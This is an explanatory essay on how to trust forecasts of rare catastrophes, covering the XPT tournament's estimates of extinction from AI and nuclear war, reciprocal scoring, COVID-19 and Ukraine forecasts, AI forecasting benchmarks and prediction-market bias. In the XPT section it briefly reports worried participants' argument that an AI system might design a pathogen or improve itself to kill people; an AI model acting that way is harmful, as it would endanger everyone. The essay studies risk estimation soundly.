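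Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. Taleb's group wants strong precautions against risks that could spread through a whole system, but accepts that some claims of risk are frivolous. To identify the frivolous claims, someone has to judge how likely each risk is. Otherwise, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

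Taleb and colleagues were not persuaded. They ask whether changing the estimate for a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would affect any practical decision. The two sides even disagree about *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), in which Taleb and Tetlock wrote that yes-or-no bets capture real-world risks poorly. Tetlock remembers the paper as an acknowledgement that the two approaches were complementary, while Taleb says it meant "the exact opposite".

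Taleb is right that one probability is not enough, but forecasters can give several. Suppose they put the chance of a disaster that kills more than 10 million people at 1%, more than 100 million at 0.3%, and more than a billion at 0.1%. The expected number of deaths must then lie between about 1.3 million and 10.7 million. This range is wide but much more useful than the 1% alone. However, at either end of the range, most of the expected deaths come from the 0.1% estimate, the one for which there is the least evidence of forecasters' skill. Tetlock and colleagues concede that nobody has tested whether superforecasters can handle such extreme risks. They expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, but do not know how quickly.

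### Grading forecasts against other forecasts

Tetlock and others have looked for a way to reward careful forecasts when the answer will come too late or never. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method that the XPT used for its long-range questions. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams, ask each person to predict the other team's median forecast, and can pay them as soon as both teams have answered. If everyone expects the other team to try hard to get the right answer, the best way to predict its forecast is to do the same.

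This depends on what people expect of each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without doing any work, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, none of them would gain by changing only their own answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, and that careful work leads everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing that work too.

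The XPT's specialists had reason to leave out information that the other team might not know. To prevent this, the researchers propose large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This works for an obscure news article, but less well for expertise that is hard to explain, like McCluskey's knowledge of machine learning.

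The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online, who answered ten questions about the end of that month, on subjects such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices, earthquakes and the temperature in New York. The researchers promised one group prizes for the best Brier scores, promised another prizes for the estimates closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and told a third that nobody would score their answers. The groups' median standardised errors (lower is better) were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34 respectively. Reciprocal scoring therefore worked about as well as ordinary scoring, although it did slightly worse on a second measure that used each person's full range of estimates. None of the questions was about a rare catastrophe, and people could look up recent figures for all of them.

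In a second study, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in August 2020 how many American lives 13 different COVID-19 policies would save. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for American COVID-19 deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. The similar rankings suggest the method produces consistent answers, but consistent answers can still be far too low. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the differences were small.

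Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring works in settings like these, but doubt that it works for extinction by AI, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Future participants can also easily copy the published medians from the XPT. If estimates in the next tournament fall in a narrower range, the reason may only be that participants have read the earlier results.

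The method's defenders do not treat agreement as proof of accuracy. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) calls it a silver standard, the gold standard being to check forecasts against events. The paper proposes pairing each long-range question with short-range questions about possible warning signs, and trusting reciprocal scores only if they prove useful, for example by predicting things that researchers can check. It also suggests letting forecasters practise on simulated worlds, where events with a probability below 1% can happen often enough for people to learn from them. However, forecasters who do well in a simulation may not do as well in the real world.

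### Whether a doubtful number is better than none

The economist Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he defends publishing such estimates, though he admits that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Politicians who hold hearings on AI or engineered pandemics already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, usually without saying how large. With a published figure, they can say whether they think it is too high or too low, and explain why. Karger compares such estimates to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s.

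A later project of Karger's shows how numbers can make a disagreement clearer. It brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half comparatively sceptical. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Each person spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, but the estimates hardly changed. When the organisers asked about a broader set of AI disasters over the next 1,000 years, however, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was evidently about when AI would become dangerous. This would have been hard to discover if the groups had only called the risk "serious" or "overblown".

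The same project also supports Narayanan and Kapoor on one point. The organisers looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might bring the groups together. Participants expected even the best of these to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. The numbers helped them understand what they disagreed about, but they did not expect the next few years to show who was right.

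Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani called societal resilience (a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected defence against AI risks. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* also favours resilience over extraordinary restrictions on AI, and discusses why governments have been reluctant to pay for it. A government can improve its hospitals and computer security without deciding whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.38% or 3%. But it still has to decide how much to spend on each, which depends partly on how likely it thinks a pandemic or a major cyberattack is.

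## How forecasting tournaments and platforms have done on rare events

People who recommend deference and people who reject it both cite the XPT, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its shorter-range questions now have answers, so we can check some of the participants' forecasts.

### Inside the XPT

About 500 people applied to the XPT, and analysts sorted them by their publications and work history. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general (Morris 2023, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*). The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000.

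Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts and revised their answers. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants wrote more than five million words of explanation. Their teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners received cash prizes.

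Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had set money aside to reward accurate forecasts for 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, but also asked participants for unrewarded forecasts of their own. The published medians come mainly from these answers, which weakens the objection that the scoring kept specialists' knowledge out of the forecasts.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left.

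| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The nuclear estimates in the expert column come from only about a dozen people, and the AI estimates from about 30. The two groups differed even more in relative terms over shorter periods. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the organisers, gives median estimates for extinction from AI by 2030 of 0.02% for the experts and 0.0001% for the superforecasters, a 200-fold difference.

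Both groups put the probability of extinction from causes outside human control, such as an asteroid impact, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more alarmed about every risk. Scientists have a long record of asteroid impacts, and both groups could use it. A reader could defer to either group on asteroids, but could also check the record directly. Readers need forecasters more for AI and nuclear war, but the estimates for those risks depend on which group they choose.

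The results also depend on who was willing to join. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about these risks. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the danger. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Nobody knows how much this changed the medians, but it may have raised both groups' medians, because people who found the subject silly had little reason to spend four months on it.

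In the summer of 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of a very similar catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. Their figure may be higher because the site attracts people who already worry about such things. Someone who had decided to adopt an aggregated forecast that summer could have chosen 9%, 20% or 30%.

There is less evidence on engineered pandemics. The organisers left the question out of the tournament because their funders feared that a public debate would spread dangerous information, and asked it once in a survey afterwards. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 0.8%, slightly below their 1% for a natural one, but they had not debated either estimate.

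### Four months of argument

At the start, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. If the superforecasters had learned from the experts that the danger was greater than they thought, their estimate should have risen, but it fell too.

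If the two groups had followed Lewis's advice to treat each other as equals, both should have finished near 1.8%, the result of averaging the log odds of their opening estimates. Instead, many of the world's most accurate forecasters hardly changed their estimates after hearing the specialists' arguments. Either they had good reason to think that the specialists were not their equals on this question, or both groups were stubborn.

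Karger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, rather than methodically weighing clues about the distant future, and do so more freely when nobody will be able to embarrass them by showing they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

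The format did not help participants agree. They knew most of their teammates only as anonymous usernames on a website, and one recalled waiting over a week for replies. Karger saw experts cite the estimates in Toby Ord's book and superforecasters reply that these were one philosopher's opinions, not evidence. But more time would probably not have produced agreement, since participants in Karger's later project on AI risk had more time and still disagreed.

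The superforecasters mainly doubted that advanced AI would cause extinction, rather than that it would arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The median superforecaster who answered then raised the risk of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert raised it from 2% to 6%, which still left a sixfold gap. Hadshar's summary of the debates suggests why. Sceptics thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. The worried participants answered that an AI system might design a pathogen or improve itself, and would need to succeed only once.

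Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This could be justified, since advances in AI could make both of the others more likely. But each forecast could also partly reflect how fragile the forecaster thinks the world is. If so, the people on a panel share an error that averaging cannot remove, and a panel with a different mix of temperaments would give a different number.

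Forecasters who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth who predicted best, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, though only five experts were in this group. A reader who trusts this kind of skill would estimate the risk at around 0.1% or 0.2%. But the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they had known and argued with for years, so their advantage may have come from familiarity.

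Even so, the groups agreed fairly well on what to do. The organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, and both gave the largest share to AI.

### The first 38 answers

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, counting each date as a separate question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

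These results support deference over a typical reader's own guess, as does the finding that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules that anyone could apply, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

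The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. One of the XPT's short-range questions, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, was whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2024. A rule that always predicts "no change" does well on such questions until the event happens. Its success is therefore no reason to use it for nuclear war, but it does show that good scores on these questions are weak evidence of skill at judging rare events.

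Participants badly underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
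| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four outcomes were unrelated, multiplying the probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast AI was improving, and if they count as a single outcome, the average probabilities favour the experts by only 2.5 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between. Either way, the experts predicted how soon AI would reach a given level more accurately than the superforecasters, though both groups expected it later than it happened.

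Clean energy progressed more slowly than forecast, whereas AI progressed faster. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, when the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on energy. The results therefore don't support a general rule of trusting specialists on technology.

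For someone deciding whom to believe about extinction, the most important finding is that accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-range risks. The researchers divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' forecasts of risks by 2100. In the XPT, therefore, Lewis's check on who has forecast well in the past favours neither the pessimists nor the optimists.

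The result might have been clearer if the participants had differed more in skill, but nearly all were competent and their scores were close together. There were also only 38 questions. The questions for 2030 may be more informative. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, to which the superforecasters gave 1% and the experts 9%. If he does, that will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but it will again be evidence only about the speed of AI progress, not about what happens afterwards.

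News of that progress in AI changed the estimates of some groups of forecasters but not others. After the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the chance of an AI catastrophe implied by Metaculus forecasts rose from 6% to 15%. When the XPT's organisers contacted a few participants again in May 2023, most kept their original estimates.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were more accurate than generalists about which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not about which borders would change. Knowledge of a field can therefore remain useful over decades. This may not extend to nuclear war, because forecasters can learn from many past cases of nuclear weapons spreading but almost none of nuclear war.

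### Nuclear war and engineered pandemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's later studies cover narrower risks and break them into parts. In the 2024 nuclear survey, Williams and colleagues asked how particular events would change the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, which the median expert had put at 5%. The median expert gave a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. If one person held all three views, half of that person's 5% would come from futures with an invasion (25% of 10% is 2.5%). If there had been no invasion by 2030, that person should lower their estimate to about 3.3%.

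This makes the forecast easier to use and to check. If an invasion happens before 2045, a reader who has adopted the 5% forecast can update it using the panel's own estimate of how an invasion would change the risk. The experts also gave a 5% chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, which they thought would triple the risk, while the superforecasters put the chance of such a conflict at 1.8%. These events are common enough to show which group judges the early steps better. The arithmetic is only approximate, because the medians may come from different people.

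The survey's two panels disagreed about the risk, but spending $500 million to promote a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states looks worthwhile on either panel's numbers. The median expert thought that the network would cut a 5% risk by 25%, and that the money would raise the network's chance of being built from 15% to 25%. Together, these estimates imply that the campaign would reduce the risk by 0.125 percentage points. If a catastrophe killed exactly 10 million people, the campaign would prevent 12,500 deaths on average, at $40,000 each. The superforecasters thought that the network would cut a 1% risk by 15%, and that the money would raise its chance of being built from 10% to 18%. By their estimates, the campaign would prevent 1,200 deaths on average, at about $417,000 each. American safety regulators often accept costs of several million dollars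 for each death prevented.

Some decisions do depend on which group's forecasts are used. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy asks whether faster scientific progress is worth the added danger of biological catastrophe, and treats the XPT's forecasts as the best available. His results differ greatly depending on whether the superforecasters or the experts are right. In such cases, Karger advises trying both sets of numbers and being unsure of the conclusion if they give different answers.

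A median can also hide wide disagreement. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment held three workshops on crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. It gave 36 nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters one-page scenarios set in 2029, each beginning with 25 deaths. Participants estimated the chance that the crisis would escalate from each threshold to the next. The thresholds ran from 100 more deaths, through a nuclear alert and a regional nuclear strike, to an attack on an American state. Participants could discuss how a war might escalate but could not reveal their estimates.

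The estimates varied so widely that the organisers called the uncertainty extraordinary. They attributed it mainly to real disagreement about how wars escalate, not to the method. For example, participants disagreed about whether an adversary would put its nuclear forces on alert before or after deaths mounted. Averaging such answers still cancels some errors, but anyone who uses the average should know how far apart the answers were. The organisers urge forecasters to publish that uncertainty with their estimates.

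In 2025 the institute published a study on AI and biology with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. These annual rates come to about 3% and 14% over ten years. Most of the experts did not expect AI to reach that level until after 2030, but further testing showed that a model released in April 2025 had already done so.

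A reader who defers to this panel should apparently have raised their estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% as soon as the test result came out. Few individuals could have produced such a specific update on their own. But the same experts had been wrong by at least five years about when AI would pass the test, so they may also have misjudged how passing it would affect the risk. They thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

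### Percentages and odds

The way researchers ask for a small probability can affect the estimate far more than the choice of panel. Alongside the XPT, Karger's team surveyed several hundred members of the public online. Their median estimate was 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The AI figure was close to the experts', and the figure for any cause was between the experts' and the superforecasters'. The researchers then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of unlikely events and asked again. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

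The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although nobody had told these people anything new about AI. In the 1978 study of causes of death, a different starting figure changed the students' estimates for botulism about fourfold. In a follow-up to the XPT survey, the researchers removed the lowest of the known probabilities from the list, and several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, without having a particular number in mind.

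People can also use an ordinary percentage to mean "unlikely". Karger describes an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

Known probabilities can also help forecasters estimate rare risks. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. Karger then said that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and changed the answer to one in 70,000. The true figure is about one in 50,000. The comparison worked because Rodriguez knew something about both dangers, whereas judging whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than death by lightning is harder.

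When Karger spoke in 2024, nobody had given the superforecasters or experts the list of known probabilities that the public saw. They would probably change their answers less than the public did, because superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities and many experts had settled views. But even a tenfold drop would be bigger than the gap between the two groups on AI extinction. It would lower the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 0.038%, and a reader who defers to them can't know which figure they would stand by.

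Morris describes researchers' plans to test whether top forecasters contradict themselves when estimating very small probabilities, and whether they can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Another idea is to ask whether a risk is larger or smaller than a familiar one, as Karger did with lightning. By 2024, a team led by Pavel Atanasov had asked a few hundred people questions with known answers in different ways, and some ways produced more accurate estimates than others. Karger warned that this result might not hold up in a larger sample. In the 2025 follow-up to the XPT, the institute still listed methods for low-probability forecasts among its future work.

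### COVID-19 and the invasion of Ukraine

On 20 February 2020 there were about 76,000 confirmed cases of COVID-19, nearly all in China. Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the total would pass 200,000 within a month. By 20 March it was above 230,000.

This miss is more serious than a false alarm would have been, because the outcome favours an estimate of 30% over one of 3% by 10 to 1. But even well-calibrated forecasters will sometimes give 3% to an event that then happens, and people remember this one because it was the start of a pandemic. The superforecasters may also have expected the pandemic to grow more slowly, since new cases in China were falling at the time.

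Scott Alexander discussed the forecast in his April 2020 essay *A Failure, But Not of Prediction*. He argued that officials and journalists made the worse mistake by ignoring the possibility of a pandemic because they had no proof that one was coming. A chance of 10% or 20% would have been enough to justify strong measures. In general, a precaution is worth taking when the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent.

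By this rule, a 3% risk was enough to justify anything that cost less than about a thirty-third of what it would save, such as buying some masks. So a person who relied on a forecast that turned out to be badly wrong could still have prepared sensibly. But such a forecast could lead to the wrong decision about expensive measures, and errors in a small probability do the most harm when the decision is close. For example, if closing schools were worthwhile only when the risk was above 10%, a government that relied on the 3% forecast would have kept them open.

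Forecasts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine were better. Metaculus asked on 11 December 2021 whether Russia would invade before 2023. Four days later, when about 100 people had answered, the crowd's estimate was 34%. It reached 45% by 28 January and jumped to about 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

The first two forecasts had Brier scores of 0.44 and 0.30, worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Only the last, at 0.09, was clearly better. But nobody would have started from 50%, because large invasions are rare and many informed people thought that this one would not happen. On the day the crowd said 34%, *Foreign Policy* published an article arguing that Moscow probably would not move on Ukraine, and on 9 February Al Jazeera ran a headline saying that Russia would not invade. A reader who followed the crowd would have had over two months' warning of a serious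 risk, and would have seen the probability rise as the evidence grew.

The late jump is less impressive because the crowd was probably reacting to public warnings. On 11 February the US national security adviser said that an invasion could begin at any time and urged Americans to leave Ukraine. The crowd did respond quickly, and it gave the warnings more weight than some commentators did.

These two cases can't show how often crowds miss disasters, because people tell such stories when the outcome was dramatic. They do suggest that crowds need visible evidence. Newspapers carried satellite pictures of Russian troops for months before the invasion, whereas in February 2020 the early spread of the virus outside China was mostly invisible. Neither forecast was for an event as rare as nuclear war, and a crowd's 34% forecast of an invasion doesn't show how well it would forecast an event with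 a 0.3% chance.

### Forecasts by AI systems

People who don't want to wait for a panel can now ask an AI system for a forecast. ForecastBench, a project led by Karger, compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers are not yet known. In October 2025 the best language model still scored worse than the superforecasters, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. The researchers projected from the trend that the two would be level around November 2026. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports that Tetlock told a conference in June 2026 that AI might soon be "very close to, or beyond, the best humans".

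Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its criticisms are specific. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that all the questions have yes-or-no answers, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of superforecasters working in teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some entrants submit live market prices as their forecasts. A system that did this could score well without adding any information to those prices.

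Copying also matters when combining forecasts. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a prompt that tells the model to start from base rates, as a good human forecaster would, and to consult human predictions on sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus where they exist. This is sensible advice for making an accurate forecast, but a reader who then averaged the model's forecast with the one on Metaculus would be counting the same crowd twice. Models trained on much the same text would probably share mistakes too, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people.

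None of this shows whether an AI system can estimate a very small probability. ForecastBench reports overall accuracy, and nobody seems to have published a comparison between AI systems and superforecasters on rare events alone. Such a test would be more practical for AI systems than for people, because it needs thousands of questions, which a model could answer in a day but no human panel would agree to sit through. Researchers would still have to write the questions and wait for the outcomes. Using past events would not save much time, because a model's training data often includes the outcomes.

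## What prediction-market prices say about unlikely events

A panel of forecasters can take months to produce an estimate, but the price in a prediction market changes with every trade. In a crisis, the price may be the only up-to-date estimate. On 3 March, three days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Polymarket posted a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation in 2026.

### The contract behind the 22%

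Polymarket first listed the question in November 2025 and eventually offered separate contracts for a detonation by 31 March, by 30 June and by the end of 2026. Few people were interested until the war began. Futurism reports that traders bet about $10,000 on the Friday before the strikes and almost $244,000 on the following Tuesday. Critics found the market that Tuesday. Polymarket deleted its post and withdrew the contracts after people had traded about $850,000 on them.

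The contract covered tests and accidents as well as attacks. Polymarket had used the same clause in the rules of a 2025 contract, so it was not a drafting error. But journalists reported the price as the chance of an attack. Truthout's *Polymarket Takes Down Betting on Nuclear Detonation After Backlash* gave it as a 22% chance that a bomb would be "dropped" by 2027, and 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* described a bet on "the possibility of nuclear war".

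The price alone doesn't show how much of the 22% was for attacks. Manifold's play-money market *Nuclear weapon used offensively in 2026* stood at 5% in April. If that had also been the right probability in early March, attacks would have made up less than a quarter of the 22%. Traders were certainly thinking about tests. According to Struct, which publishes Polymarket's trading records, a contract on a Russian test by the end of June drew $4.6 million, several times as much as the contracts on a detonation of any kind.

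Polymarket had run similar contracts before. According to AlienWP's *Polymarket pulls nuclear war betting markets after backlash*, one in 2023 implied a chance of up to 19% and one in 2025 traded near 12%, and both resolved to "No". These two outcomes are only weak evidence that the prices were too high, favouring a true chance of 1% a year over the market prices by about 1.4 to 1. To judge whether such prices are too high, we need to look at how thousands of other contracts turned out and how people trade them.

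### The cost of waiting

A price can overstate a small probability even when every trader knows the true one. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months, a "No" share cost about 96 cents. A buyer at that price would have earned about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. That is close to what a safe investment might pay, so few people had a reason to buy more "No" shares and push the price up to 99 or 100 cents.

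Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as a discounted probability:

price = probability of payment × D(τ),

where D(τ) is the value today of a dollar that arrives after a time τ. If D is 0.96, a share that is certain to pay a dollar is worth 96 cents.

This formula can't hold for both sides of a contract at once. Traders on Polymarket can always exchange one dollar for a pair of shares, one "Yes" and one "No", so the two prices have to add up to about a dollar. A discount on the likely side therefore raises the price of the unlikely side. When "No" costs 96 cents, "Yes" costs about 4 cents, even if it has almost no chance of paying.

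If the event's true probability is p, a buyer of "No" who wants to be paid for waiting will offer at most (1 − p)D. The price of "Yes" can therefore stay as high as 1 − (1 − p)D without giving anyone a good reason to bet against it. The table shows this maximum when D is 0.96.

| True probability | Highest "Yes" price that is not worth correcting |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.0 cents |
| 0.1% | 4.1 cents |
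| 1% | 5.0 cents |
| 5% | 8.8 cents |
| 20% | 23.2 cents |

A price of 4 cents with a year left is compatible with a chance of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 25, and these differences matter a great deal for rare catastrophes.

To measure the discount, Gebele and Matthes looked at contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for a week and never fell sharply afterwards. These contracts tend to be cheaper the further they are from settlement, and correcting for the discount removed between 48% and 88% of this pattern. Some of the measured discount may reflect real doubt about the outcome, since an outcome priced at 95 cents is not always certain. The discount also depends on the exchange. Kalshi pays interest on the money traders lock up, and Polymarket now pays 4% a year on some long-running contracts, which should reduce the surcharge on unlikely events.

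The delay before payout explains little of the 22% figure. In early March, the year-end nuclear contract had ten months to run. If traders wanted a return of 4% a year, the discount factor D was about 0.97, and a "Yes" price of 22 cents could have reflected a true probability as low as 19%. Anyone sure there would be no detonation could have bought "No" for 78 cents and made 28% in ten months, far more than needed to compensate for the delay.

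### Do cheap bets lose money?

If Polymarket has a favourite-longshot bias, people who buy cheap shares should lose money on average. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) tested this in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* by comparing the price of each share with what it eventually paid, using records of 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. For shares that cost less than 10 cents, the result depended on how they averaged the returns. Buyers lost 19.3% of the money they spent, and the average contract lost 6.3%. But when they grouped related contracts into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and gave every event equal weight, the average return was a 4.1% gain.

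All three figures come from the same purchases. An invented example with three events shows how this can happen.

| Event | Contracts | Money spent on cheap shares | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $100 | +40% |
| B | 8 | $100 | −10% |
| C | 1 | $800 | −15% |

The average event returns 5%. But eight of the ten contracts belong to event B, so the average contract loses 5.5%. And buyers spent most of their money on event C, so as a group they lose 9%.

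On Polymarket, too, events with many contracts tended to have lower returns, which pulled down the average across contracts. This is possibly because long lists of candidates include many hopeless ones, although returns did not fall steadily as the lists got longer. The events that attracted the most money also had especially poor returns. The 19.3% loss is imprecise because a few large events dominate it, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

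Someone reading the news is most likely to see prices from popular markets, so the average by money is probably the most relevant of the three. Cheap shares in politics lost 46% when averaged by money and 16% when averaged by contract, while those in sports made a profit on both measures. If the 46% loss applied equally at every price below 10 cents, a political contract priced at 5 cents would have a 2.7% chance of paying out.

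The average return on cheap shares can be negative even when their prices are slightly too low on average, so a gambler's losses don't directly measure how wrong the probabilities are. Suppose one share costs 1 cent and has a 0.5% chance of paying, and another costs 9 cents and has a 10% chance. The first loses 50% on average and the second gains 11%, so the average return is a loss of about 19%. Yet the average price, 5 cents, is slightly below the average chance, 5.25%. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted each contract equally in real data, they found that cheap shares paid out 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied, even though the average return was negative. The overpricing was evidently worst among the cheapest shares, which are the most like bets on a catastrophe.

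A high win rate from betting against unlikely events doesn't prove that cheap contracts are overpriced. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, simulated a trader who bet against every unlikely temperature one to two days ahead. The trader won 97.8% of 11,924 bets but lost 0.13% before fees, because the few large losses slightly exceeded the total from the many small wins.

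The year-end nuclear contract cost more than 10 cents, so it wasn't a longshot by this definition, but political prices have a related bias across the whole range. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Political prices were too close to 50%, particularly long before the outcome, so unlikely events happened less often than their prices implied.

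Le's correction multiplies the log odds of a price by a slope, much as the Good Judgment Project's statisticians did with their combined forecasts. The slope was 1.73 for political contracts on Kalshi more than a month from closing, and averaged 1.45 for politics on Polymarket. The log odds of 22% are −1.27. Multiplying by Polymarket's 1.45 gives −1.84, or 14%, and multiplying by Kalshi's 1.73 gives −2.19, or 10%.

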